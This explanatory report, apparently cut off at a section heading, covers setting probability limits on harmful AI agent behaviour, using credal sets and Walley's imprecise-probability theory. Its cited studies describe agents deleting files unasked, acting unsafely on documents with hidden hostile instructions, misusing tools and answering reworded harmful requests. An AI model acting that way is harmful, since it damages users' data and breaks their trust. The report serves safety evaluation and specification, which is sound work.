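# Specifying Acceptable AI Behavior with Probability Intervals Instead of Point Probabilities

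## What does it mean to set a probability limit on an AI system's behavior?

A probability limit on an AI system's behavior is a requirement that some outcome, usually a harmful one, happen no more often than a stated rate. Systems built on large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) need such limits because their behavior is partly random. The same request can produce a sound answer one time and a harmful one the next, and no amount of testing could show that such a system will never do harm. Whoever writes its specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, therefore has to state the highest acceptable rate of harm.

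A probability limit on an AI system's behavior is usually stated as a point probability, a single number such as 0.001. The alternative is an interval, or more generally a set of probabilities, an approach the statistician Peter Walley set out in his influential 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The choice comes up both when someone specifies acceptable behavior and when someone reports test results. In both cases, the probability means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

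### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it might write next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects everything after it, so two runs on the same prompt can produce very different answers.

Operators can set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time, but in practice the outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to arithmetic. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together at that moment, which users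 can't see or control. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, describes the same cause and adds that operators could remove it by no longer grouping requests together, but that this would severely reduce throughput.

A single answer can therefore hide a good deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had all had safety training. When they took only the most probable answer, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. The quantity they set out to estimate is the simplest probability of a behavior: fix one prompt, imagine running it without end, and take the share of outputs that a judge would class as harmful. (The judge in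 their experiments is another model, which makes mistakes of its own.)

### Per output, per task, per deployment

An agent, meaning a model that carries out work with software tools, takes many actions during a task, so it is natural to set the limit per task. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, tested agents on 480 office tasks and defined the probability of success as the chance that a single run on a randomly chosen task succeeds. They ran every task eight times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 23.0% of single runs. It succeeded at least once in eight tries on 40.0% of the tasks, and all eight times on only 11.0%. One can define the probability of harm per task in the same way.

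A probability limit of 0.001 means little without a unit, such as per task or per deployment, because small probabilities add up over many tasks. If each task carries a probability *p* of harm and the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, that is about 0.63 over 1,000 tasks and 0.99 over 5,000. Keeping the probability over 1,000 tasks to 0.001 would require a rate per task of about one in a million. As Angell and colleagues point out, even that rate would produce one harmful output a day on average in a chatbot that receives a million queries a day.

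The rest of this report uses the example of an office agent that handles a company's email and files. Each task ends in one of three ways: the agent completes it safely, refuses it needlessly, or takes a harmful action, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider. Real agents can also fail harmlessly, but the example leaves this out. The company's specification allows a harmful outcome with a probability of at most 0.001 per task, and this maximum is called the acceptance limit. The company counts refusals separately, because an agent that refused every task would meet any limit on harm but be useless. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) score real agents similar to this one in simulated mail, calendar, chat and file services. On their safety tasks, an agent earns up to 1 for completing the work safely, 0 for doing nothing, and as little as −1 for harmful actions.

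### Why the rate depends on the mix of uses

A probability per task is an average over tasks, so it depends on which tasks are included. Many of the safety tasks in ClawsBench contain a trap, such as a document with hidden hostile instructions, and fully equipped agents took unsafe actions at rates of 7% to 33%. The tasks in APEX-Agents are ordinary professional work with no instructions to delete files, and agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, or 0.12%. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those 36 runs, and three of the eight models accounted for none. The two tests cover different models and count different things as unsafe, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference in rates.

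The same agent can meet a limit in one office and exceed it in another. Suppose, for illustration, that the office agent takes a harmful action in 10% of tasks that contain a trap and in 0.01% of routine ones. In an office where one task in 1,000 contains a trap, the overall rate of harmful actions is about 0.0002, well within the limit. Where one task in 50 contains a trap, the rate is about 0.0021, more than twice the limit.

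A specification has to name the mix of uses as well as the probability limit. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw a representative sample of real ChatGPT conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply in each, and count the misbehavior. They argue that prompts chosen for their difficulty are useful for stress tests but are a poor guide to how often something will go wrong in use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute mix by running recent OpenAI models on public conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the resulting rates were within about a factor of three of those in real use. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most tied to agents' work than for the rest, which makes old chat logs a weak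 basis for certifying an office agent.

The probability of a behavior also depends on how a request is worded and on the software environment the model runs in. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would commit "calculator hacking" (calling up web search as if it were a calculator) in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, rather than to the choice of conversations.

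### What is allowed and what is known

A probability interval can express either a permitted range or an estimated range. The permitted range is the set of probabilities that a specification allows for an outcome. For harmful actions by the office agent, it runs from 0 to 0.001. Somebody chooses this range by weighing harm against usefulness, and because it is a rule, no test result could prove it false. The estimated range is the set of probabilities that the available evidence leaves open, and more testing will usually narrow it. An estimated range of 0 to 0.001 would be a claim about how often the agent actually takes harmful actions, and it could be wrong.

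People who test measuring instruments have kept the two apart for a long time. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, uses the term "tolerance interval" for the permissible values of a property and "coverage interval" for the values that a measurement leaves plausible, at a stated probability. One of its examples is waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. The limit is a business or policy decision; what a given sample contains is a matter for the laboratory. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), the current international standard on checking conformity, likewise defines permissible values separately from the uncertainty of the measurement. (A reader who looks up the OIML guide should know that its "tolerance limit" corresponds to the acceptance limit here, and that it uses "acceptance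 limit" for a cut-off on measured values.)

Mistaking a permitted range for an estimated one leads to false confidence. An office manager might read "harmful actions: 0 to 0.001 per task" in an agent's specification and take it for a test result, even though nobody has tested the agent. The manager would then plan for at most 20 incidents in a month of 20,000 tasks. If the true rate is 0.005, there will be about 100.

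The reverse mistake, copying a measurement's uncertainty into the specification, weakens the standard. Suppose a small trial leaves open any rate from 0 to 0.004, and a colleague adopts that interval as the acceptable range. The limit has quadrupled only because the trial was small. A smaller trial would have loosened it further, so developers could get a more lenient limit by testing less.

### Chance in the system, ignorance about it

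The width of an estimated probability range reflects how little we know about the chance of an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with a standard example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, so the draw is uncertain only because of chance. The probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, because we also don't know how many marbles are blue. Counting the marbles would tell us the proportion, but the next draw would be as random as before.

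The office agent resembles the blue marbles. Even if the company knew that the harm rate was exactly 0.0007, it would not know whether the next task would go wrong, and it could not find out through further testing. Further testing is useful when the company knows only that the rate lies between 0.0002 and 0.003, because it can narrow that range. Chance would remain even if the software had no randomness. Every prompt would then have a fixed result, but the company would still not know which task was coming next, so the rate per task could still be 0.0007.

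When an outcome is rare, estimating its probability precisely takes many samples. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples give a best estimate of 0.001, but Angell and colleagues note that the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. (Their paper prints the upper end as 0.00018, evidently a slip in the exponent.) A company that looked only at the best estimate would find its agent exactly at the limit of 0.001, but the true rate could plausibly be half that or nearly double it.

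### Credal sets, and a rule for accepting a system

With three possible outcomes, an interval for the probability of harm does not show how the remaining probability is split between the other two. An equilateral triangle can show all three probabilities. Its bottom left corner is labelled "done safely", its bottom right corner "needlessly refused" and its top corner "harmful action". Each point in the triangle represents one way of dividing probability among the outcomes. At a corner, that outcome is certain. Elsewhere, an outcome's probability is the point's distance from the side opposite that outcome's corner, divided by the triangle's height, so the probability of harm depends only on how high the point lies above the base. The permitted range is a strip along the base, one millimetre thick if the triangle is a metre tall.

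Now suppose that the company knows how the agent performs in each of three departments but not how much work each will send it.

| Department | Done safely | Needlessly refused | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.9500 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 |
| Legal | 0.9000 | 0.0990 | 0.0010 |
| Finance | 0.9300 | 0.0682 | 0.0018 |

Each row is a point near the bottom left corner. Any division of the work among the departments gives a weighted average of the rows, and these averages fill the small, very flat triangle between the three points. This triangle is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that every mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the set as a "credal committee", in which each distribution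 is one member's opinion and the committee represents what someone believes.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. On the drawing, the lower and upper probabilities of harm are the heights of the region's lowest and highest points, 0.0005 and 0.0018. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, so the upper probability of harm, 0.0018, is 1 minus the lower probability of no harm, 0.9982. Bounds that someone writes down directly may not fit together in this way, and Walley's theory gives conditions for checking them. The set also contains more information than the intervals derived from it. For example, the intervals alone would allow a harm rate of 0.0018 together with a safe completion rate of 0.90, but no division of the work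 produces that pair.

The main rule is that a system is acceptable only if the upper end of its estimated range lies below the acceptance limit. On the drawing, the whole estimated region must fit inside the strip. The office agent fails because the upper end of its range, 0.0018, is above the limit of 0.001. It would pass if the company used it only in the sales department.

The OIML guide supports a rule of nearly this form. If a 95% coverage interval lies wholly within the permitted values, the probability that the item conforms is at least 95%. If the interval crosses the limit, conformity remains undecided unless one knows more about how probability is spread across the interval. The guide also describes a laxer and very common practice of accepting an item whenever its measured value is within the limit. For an item measured right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be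 50%.

The burden of proof does not always favor caution. In the guide's example of speed enforcement, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h write a ticket only if the reading is at least about 107. The same policy would keep the office agent in use until the lower end of its estimated range passed 0.001. The rule above instead puts the burden on whoever wants to deploy the agent, which makes deployment harder for a developer with a safe system but a small testing budget.

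## Why might a single number not be enough?

A company could drop the range and compare its best estimate of the harm rate with the limit of 0.001. Most of the arguments against doing so come from philosophers, economists and statisticians who studied how to express uncertainty long before language models existed. These arguments concern the estimated range, not the permitted one.

### What a point estimate leaves out

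Suppose two vendors each offer an office agent with an estimated harm rate of 0.001 per task. The first vendor saw one harmful action in 1,000 test tasks, and the second saw 100 in 100,000. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00003 to 0.0056 for the first agent and from about 0.0008 to 0.0012 for the second. A buyer who sees only "0.001" can't tell that the first estimate is much less certain.

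A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the "weight" of the evidence in 1921. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to its weight. The philosopher James M. Joyce contrasts weight with balance, which is the direction the evidence points. A coin that came up heads in half of 100 tosses and a coin that has never been tossed both seem to deserve a probability of 1/2 for heads. A credal set can represent the difference by assigning 1/2 to the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 to the second.

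However, the width of a range is only a rough guide to the weight of evidence behind it. When two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, the range is wide even though they have supplied plenty of evidence. New evidence can also widen a range, which statisticians call dilation.

### Ellsberg's bets

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the best-known argument that people treat known and unknown chances differently. It challenges the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice. Anyone who obeys these axioms bets as if every event had a probability.

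One of Ellsberg's tests uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each color. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the color chosen. Most people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, but they would rather draw from Urn II, whether they bet on red or black. No probabilities fit these choices, because if red is more likely from Urn II than from Urn I, black must be less likely from Urn II.

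Ellsberg's other test uses the urn of 90 marbles from the previous section, with 30 red and 60 blue or yellow. His own version had black balls instead of blue. He offered a choice between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Pays $100 on | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
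| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People often prefer I to II, and IV to III. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, the first preference requires *r* > *b*, but the second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*. Savage's "sure-thing principle" rules out this combination, because a yellow marble pays the same on both bets within each pair and so should not affect the choice. Yet in each pair people take the bet whose lower probability of winning is higher, as would someone who held a credal set and wanted to guard against the least favorable probability in it.

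Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by these choices after he explained the conflict. He attributed the choices to "ambiguity", which depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent.

The evidence is weaker as a guide to how people *should* choose. Ellsberg gathered his responses informally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many later experiments found the same pattern, but some suggest that it is rarer than people think. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are reacting as if whoever offers the bet might have rigged the odds. Ellsberg also mentions that someone free to choose a color can avoid the problem by tossing a fair coin to pick it, which gives an exactly even chance of winning from Urn I whatever the urn contains. A company buying an office agent can't do this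 because it can't bet that the harmful actions will happen.

### Experts who disagree

Suppose the company asks two security experts for the agent's harm rate. One answers 0.0002 and the other 0.0018. The average is 0.001, which neither expert believes. Two experts who agreed on 0.001 would produce the same average. Levi argued that a set of probabilities represents such a conflict better than an average does, whether the conflict is between two people or among one person's own judgments.

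Averaging also discards the experts' shared belief that the tasks are independent, meaning that a harmful action in one does not change the probability of a harmful action in the next. Under the averaged opinion, the probability that two given tasks both go wrong is (0.0002² + 0.0018²)/2, or about 1.6 in a million, whereas independent tasks at a rate of 0.001 would give one in a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts the loss of this shared belief against averaging. But a defender of precise probabilities has a good answer: a harmful action in the first task is evidence that the pessimist was right, so it should raise the probability for the second.

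A 1989 result by the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish is harder to answer. When members of a group differ both in their probabilities and in how they value the outcomes, any compromise that uses one set of probabilities and one set of values, other than some member's own, will in some cases go against a preference that every member shares. If the security and sales departments disagree about both the harm rate and how bad a leak would be, a compromise could lead the company to choose an option that both departments think is worse.

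### Priors meant to express ignorance

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, the probability distribution one holds before seeing the data. Without information to base a prior on, one can spread the probability evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how one describes them.

Suppose the engineers know only that the agent's harm rate lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100. If they spread probability evenly over the rate, there is about a 9% chance that the agent is within the limit of 0.001, and the mean rate is about 0.005. They could equally describe the agent by the average number of tasks per harmful action, which lies between 100 and 10,000. If they spread probability evenly over that number, the chance that the agent is within the limit is about 91%, and the mean rate is about 0.0005. They would reject the agent under the first prior and accept it under the second,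 even though they know equally little in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a real example from climate science, where the two quantities are how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, quotes a related complaint from Joyce in order to answer it. If a coin could have any bias and we spread probability evenly over the biases, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that anyone's ignorance could justify such a specific claim. For the office agent, an even prior over all rates from 0 to 1 makes every number of harmful actions in 1,000 tasks, from none to 1,000, equally likely. It therefore gives a 99.8% chance of more than one harmful action before anyone has run a test.

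Some Bayesians, such as the philosopher Jon Williamson, reply that a rule can pick out the least committal distribution, and that the language chosen to describe a problem already encodes some evidence. Others allow any consistent prior. That may be fine for private opinions, but it would let a vendor choose whichever prior made its product look best.

### The precise reply

A defender of precise probabilities can agree that 0.001 alone hides too much and still see no need for intervals. Since the true rate is unknown, one can put a probability distribution over it. The first vendor's distribution would be wide and the second's narrow, which would show how much evidence is behind each estimate.

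*Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) states that the probability of an event must equal the average of its possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be the correct one. (This paper and the two others below dated 2013 come from a 1980s debate and went online in 2013.) If the office agent's rate is either 0 or 0.002, with equal chance, the probability that the next task goes wrong is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.002 = 0.001. If a harmful action causes a loss *L*, the expected loss on that task is 0.001 × *L*, the same as if the rate were known to be 0.001. Expected loss is linear in the rate, so a single decision based on expected loss depends only on the mean rate.

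*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) argues that even the separate distribution is unnecessary, because the model that produces a probability already contains the information about its accuracy. One way to find that information is to look at how the probability changes with new evidence. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 tasks without harm. If its rate of harm was known to be 0.001, the probability of harm on the next task stays at 0.001. If the rate was either 0 or 0.002, the probability falls to about 0.00024, and a single harmful action would have raised it to 0.002. Philosophers call a probability resilient when new evidence changes it little, and Carr uses resilience to answer the argument from weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that resilience captures the difference between the two cases, but points out that it does not justify preferring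 the known chance when betting.

Carr has further objections to sets. A probability of 1/2 for heads does not commit anyone to believing that the coin is fair, so a precise number claims less about the world than Joyce suggests. A bare range also discards information, because it counts each possible rate as either in or out and leaves no room for one to be likelier than another. And its ends are as arbitrary as any single number: if the evidence is too murky to support 0.44 over 0.45, it can hardly support the range from 0.2 to 0.8 over the range from 0.2 to 0.80001. Someone could blur the ends by giving some probabilities more weight than others, but Carr argues that these weights would just be ordinary probabilities about what the evidence supports. (A separate objection, from Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, is that people with imprecise probabilities may turn down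 a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit.)

### One model in many copies

The mean is not enough when losses do not simply add up. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks for a client that will tolerate three leaks but cancel its contract after a fourth.

| In 1,000 tasks | Rate known to be 0.001 | Rate 0 or 0.002, with equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful actions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 57% |
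| Chance of four or more | 1.9% | 7.1% |

When harm is rare and the expected number of harmful actions is *m*, the chance of four or more is very close to 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6). This is 1.9% when *m* = 1 and 14.3% when *m* = 2. But the rate of 0.002 has only a 50% chance of being the true rate, so the 14.3% is halved to about 7.1%. The uncertain rate therefore makes losing the contract nearly four times as likely, even though it also makes a clean record more likely.

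The gap grows when a developer deploys one model in many copies, because every copy shares the same flaws. Imagine 1,000 offices that each give the agent 1,000 tasks. At a known rate of 0.001, the total would be close to 1,000 harmful actions, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the rate is either 0 or 0.002 for every copy at once, the expected total is still 1,000, but the actual total will be either zero or about 2,000. If each office instead used a separately built agent, with its own even chance of having the flaw, the total would again be close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Separate flaws largely average out over many offices, while a shared flaw does not, however many offices there are. (Real offices would also differ in the tasks they set, so their rates would not be identical.)

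This is a strong argument against reporting only a point estimate, but it doesn't support using credal sets. The 7.1% comes from a single, precise distribution over the two rates, which is how a precise Bayesian would calculate it.

### Is any one distribution justified?

The calculation assumed an even chance that the model has the flaw. That would be reasonable if half of 200 similar models had turned out to have it, but there may be no such record for a new kind of model. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of the flaw is between 0.1 and 0.9. The mean harm rate is then between 0.0002 and 0.0018, and the chance of four or more harmful actions is between 1.4% and 12.9%. Each value from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a different distribution, and these distributions form a credal set.

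A precise Bayesian can repeat the earlier step and put a distribution over the chance of the flaw. If that distribution is symmetrical around 0.5, its average is 0.5 and the answer is again 7.1%. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why anyone who is unsure of the first distribution should be certain of the second. A small error at the higher level can change a decision just as easily. The mean harm rate is exactly at the limit of 0.001 when the chance of the flaw is 0.50, and exceeds it when the chance is 0.51.

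Levi held that it can be rational to make no definite probability judgment, because on some evidence any single number would be, in words that Elga quotes, "unwarranted and arbitrary". He did not mean that people have exact probabilities but struggle to find them by introspection. Joyce likewise regards imprecise probabilities as the proper response to unspecific evidence, and would represent a person's beliefs with the set of all probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out.

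Walley agreed that a model should show a lack of information, and his theory does this with prices. Wheeler explains the idea in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*. On the standard Bayesian view, a probability of 0.7 means that €0.70 is your fair price for a contract that pays €1 if the event happens, and you should be ready to buy or sell at that price. Walley's theory lets you name two prices, such as €0.30 as the most you would pay for the contract and €0.70 as the least you would sell it for, and you need not trade in between. When the two prices are equal, the theory reduces to the standard one, so Wheeler regards it as a generalization of Bayesian thinking.

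Carr grants that evidence may not single out a number, but denies that anyone must therefore have an imprecise probability. Suppose you promise someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and the trousers turn out to be a borderline case. It is unclear whether you owe the money, but that doesn't mean you owe an unclear payment. Similarly, it may be unclear which precise probability is right. Carr doesn't say which one to adopt, because the view is meant to withhold judgment on that question.

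A person may be able to leave a private belief imprecise, but a company that must accept or reject an agent still needs a figure, and if the evidence allows both 0.0002 and 0.0018, the vendor will prefer the lower one. Setting bounds also takes judgment, and Walley more or less conceded that setting them exactly requires judgments as fine as those needed for a single number. But he usually treated bounds as an incomplete description, in which case they need not be exact. If the chance of the flaw is at most 0.9, it is also at most 0.95, so an engineer who is unsure can choose the looser bound without saying anything false, though a safe agent may then be rejected.

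The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests using a more complicated model of uncertainty only where a simpler one would mislead you. That might happen with the first vendor, whose agent took one harmful action in 1,000 tasks. The two "ignorance" priors above give mean rates of about 0.0020 and 0.0005, which are far apart and on opposite sides of the limit. For the second vendor, with 100 harmful actions in 100,000 tasks, they give 0.00101 and 0.00099, so the choice of prior hardly matters unless the agent is right at the limit, as this one is.

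## How do lower and upper probabilities form a consistent specification?

So far the company's specification has limited only the probability of harm, which may be at most 0.001 per task. Suppose the company now sets a permitted probability range for each of the three outcomes.

| Outcome | Lowest permitted probability | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Done safely | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Needlessly refused | 0.01 | 0.08 |
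| Harmful action | 0 | 0.001 |

(The floor on needless refusals may look odd. A safety team might want one if it suspects that an agent that never hesitates over a harmless request won't hesitate over a harmful one either.)

Ranges written one at a time can contradict each other. Even when they don't, one bound may be looser than the others imply, as is true of one of the six numbers in the table. Walley's theory has a test for each problem and a method for working out what the ranges imply about other quantities, such as the average cost of the agent's mistakes. The tests and the method are easiest to explain with the buying and selling prices from the previous section, which express a person's beliefs.

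### Gambles and their two prices

A gamble is any quantity whose payoff depends on which outcome occurs. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives the example of Jack, a contestant in a television final who may draw a ball from an urn. A green ball pays €10,000, a red ball €5,000 and a black ball nothing. The lower prevision of this gamble is the most Jack would pay for it, and the upper prevision is the least he would sell it for. If Jack knows only that the urn has no black balls, he should pay up to €5,000, since he can't lose by it. A cautious Jack would go no higher, because every ball might be red. For the same kind of reason he should sell at any price above €10,000 but not below. (Strictly, Jack commits himself to buy at every price below the lower prevision, and the theory leaves open what he does at exactly that price.)

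Lower and upper probabilities are a special case of lower and upper previsions, in which the gamble pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise.

Selling a gamble *f* for some price has the same effect as buying −*f* for minus that price. Writing L for the lower prevision and U for the upper, this gives

U(*f*) = −L(−*f*).

An insurer that covers the office agent's mistakes is selling a gamble that pays the cost of those mistakes. If the lowest premium it would accept is 0.18 per task, it values the liability at −0.18. The relation also explains the earlier rule that an event's upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. A bet that loses 1 if there is harm is the same as paying 1 up front and getting it back if there is no harm.

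The prices must be in a unit for which twice the amount is worth twice as much to the bettor. Walley (1996) points out in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* that his rules would be unreasonable for money, because someone who accepts a bet in dollars may well refuse the same bet in thousands of dollars.

### Sure loss and coherence

The host offers Jack a second prize on the same draw: €9,000 for black, €5,000 for red and nothing for green. Jack would pay €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second. If he buys both, he pays €10,500 and gets back €10,000 with a green or red ball and €9,000 with a black one. He loses at least €500 whatever he draws, so his prices incur a sure loss. To avoid sure loss, a set of buying prices must pass the following test. For any stated gambles *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, bought in any non-negative amounts λ₁, …, λₙ, the total gain

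λ₁(*f*₁ − L(*f*₁)) + … + λₙ(*f*ₙ − L(*f*ₙ))

must be zero or more under at least one outcome.

Coherence is a stronger condition than avoiding a certain loss. Suppose Jack lowers his buying price for the second prize to €4,000 and sets his minimum selling price at €6,000. Nobody can now make him lose money for certain, but his prices are still incoherent. He is willing to buy the first prize for €5,000, which would leave him €5,000 up with green, level with red and €5,000 down with black. Selling the second prize for €5,000 would have the same results with green and red but leave him only €4,000 down with black. Since he accepts the purchase, he should also accept this sale, so his minimum selling price should be €5,000. Quaeghebeur's *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence* describes incoherence in general as a set of prices that commits someone to more than they have explicitly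 stated.

### Working out further prices

Jack hasn't named a price for a third prize, which pays €2,000 for green, €3,000 for red and €4,000 for black, but his other prices imply that he should pay up to €2,800 for it. He would pay €800 for a fifth of the second prize, which would leave him €800 down with green, €200 up with red and €1,000 up with black. Buying the third prize for €2,800 gives the same result with green or red and €200 more with black, so he should accept that too. No combination of his stated prices justifies paying more.

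The €2,800 figure is the natural extension of Jack's prices to the third prize. In general, the natural extension to a gamble *f* is the highest price μ for which *f* − μ is at least as good, under every outcome, as some combination of purchases already accepted. It is the most cautious price consistent with Jack's prices, and further information could justify a higher one. Miranda advises checking for sure loss first, because if the prices incur one, the formula gives an infinite price for every gamble, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic.

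### From prices to sets of distributions

Each of Jack's prices is equivalent to a statement about probabilities. Paying €5,000 for the first prize makes sense only if its expected value is at least that much:

10,000 × P(green) + 5,000 × P(red) ≥ 5,000.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to P(green) ≥ P(black). On a triangle like the one for the office agent, each price corresponds to a straight line and excludes the distributions on one side of it. The distributions that remain form a credal set. The lowest expected value of the third prize over that set is €2,800, which occurs when 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red. The earlier calculation, which involved buying fifths of prizes, gave the same figure.

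Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, restates the theorem behind this agreement. For every coherent lower prevision L on all gambles, there is exactly one non-empty credal set M such that

L(*f*) = the smallest expected value of *f* under any distribution in M, for every gamble *f*.

Conversely, every non-empty credal set produces a coherent lower prevision in this way. The set and the prices therefore carry the same information.

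Part of the proof is easy to see. When a lower prevision covers all gambles, coherence amounts to three rules:

- L(*f*) is at least the worst payoff of *f*.
- L(λ*f*) = λL(*f*) for any positive number λ.
- L(*f* + *g*) ≥ L(*f*) + L(*g*).

The smallest expected value over a set satisfies all three. It satisfies the third because the same distribution must be used for both gambles, and the distribution that is worst for *f* may not be worst for *g*. Conversely, if a distribution lies outside a closed, convex set, a straight line (or, with more outcomes, a flat surface) separates it from the set. Every such line corresponds to a gamble, so two different credal sets always give different prices for at least one gamble.

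The word "convex" matters because several different sets of distributions can produce the same prices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* notes. For instance, the three departments described earlier, taken as three separate points, give the same bounds on every gamble as the whole triangle between them, because the extremes always occur at corners. Walley thinks the difference has no practical significance as long as behavior depends on the set alone.

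The theorem turns the tests on prices into tests on distributions. Miranda (2012) explains in *Coherent lower previsions* that prices avoid sure loss exactly when at least one distribution satisfies all of them, and that they are coherent exactly when each price is attained by some distribution that satisfies the rest. With finitely many outcomes and bounds, the credal set is a flat-sided shape, and Škulj (2022), in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities*, describes finding a natural extension as linear programming, which is finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Computers do this quickly.

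Walley objected to treating the set as a list of candidates for one true but unknown distribution. He argued that in most problems a true distribution has no useful meaning, and that prices can be justified without one. But he allowed exceptions, and the office agent's estimated range is probably one, since the agent has a rate of harm once the mix of tasks is fixed.

### Checking the company's ranges

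For ranges on single outcomes, the tests require only addition and subtraction. The lower bounds must add up to no more than 1, and the upper bounds to at least 1 (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025, *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*). The company's lower bounds add up to 0.91 and its upper bounds to 1.071, so some distribution fits them all and the ranges avoid sure loss.

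The bounds are coherent only if each lower bound is at least 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds on the other two outcomes, and each upper bound is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds on the other two.

| Bound | Stated | Implied by the other two ranges | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done safely, at least | 0.90 | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| Done safely, at most | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Needlessly refused, at least | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
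| Needlessly refused, at most | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Harmful action, at least | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Harmful action, at most | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Only the first bound fails. If the agent completed 90% of tasks safely, the other 10% would have to be refusals or harmful actions, but the specification allows at most 8.1%. The argument from prices gives the same result. Someone who sells a contract on refusal for 0.08 and a contract on harm for 0.001 takes in 0.081 and pays out 1 unless the agent completes the task safely. This is equivalent to paying 0.919 for a contract that pays 1 if the agent completes the task safely, so the stated buying price of 0.90 is too low.

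*Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) corrects unreachable bounds by replacing each with the tightest one that the set allows. Loose bounds are easy to miss. In Miranda's example of four possible winners of a tennis tournament, the lower bounds are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05, and the upper bounds are 0.55, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10. Each of the first three upper bounds is 0.05 too high. Loose bounds also occur in machine learning. *CreINNs* (2024) describes a neural network that gives a probability interval for each possible label of an input, and applies the same correction because some of the bounds may be unreachable.

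The company still has to decide what it meant. If it is happy with the refusal limit, it should replace 0.90 with 0.919. If it wanted to tolerate an agent that completes only 90% of tasks safely, it should raise the refusal limit to 0.099.

### What the specification allows mistakes to cost

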